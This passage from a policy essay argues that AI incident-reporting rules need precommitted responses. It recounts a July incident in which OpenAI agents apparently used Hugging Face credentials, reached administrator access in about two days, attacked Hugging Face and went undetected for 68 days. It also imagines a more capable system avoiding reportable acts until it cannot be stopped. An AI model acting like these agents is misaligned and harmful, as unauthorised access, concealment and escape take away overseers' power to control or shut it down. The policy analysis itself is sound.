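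Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety bill, opposes waiting for an attack before acting, even if the country would survive it. He told Mission Local that people who work on national security plan their response before an attack happens. The objection to waiting is much stronger if the failure is irreversible. A fine can't deter a company after its model has seized power, and a shutdown order is useless once copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they still depended on its machines. The agents also took only about two days to get from their first working Hugging Face credentials to administrator-level access, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days for a report.

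*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists incident reporting, a power to stop AI systems and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as three separate gaps in the law. The committee is right to separate them, because reports can't replace precautions when a mistake can't be undone.

Supporters of incident rules can answer that a catastrophic failure will probably follow smaller ones, which governments can use as warnings. The July incident partly supports this argument. The agents left their first message 68 days before the alert that exposed them, so there was plenty of time to act. But some staff saw the signs in May, and the work continued. These agents were also fairly clumsy and interfered with one another. A more capable system might avoid every reportable act until people could no longer stop it.

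Legislators could make a warning incident more useful by deciding in advance what must happen after it. In July, OpenAI itself chose which training to delay. A statute could instead require a developer to suspend work on a model as soon as its agents reach a network they have no permission to use, and to wait until an independent investigator has explained how they reached it. Applied in May, that rule would have halted the training about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would still work only if someone noticed the first escape and people could survive it.
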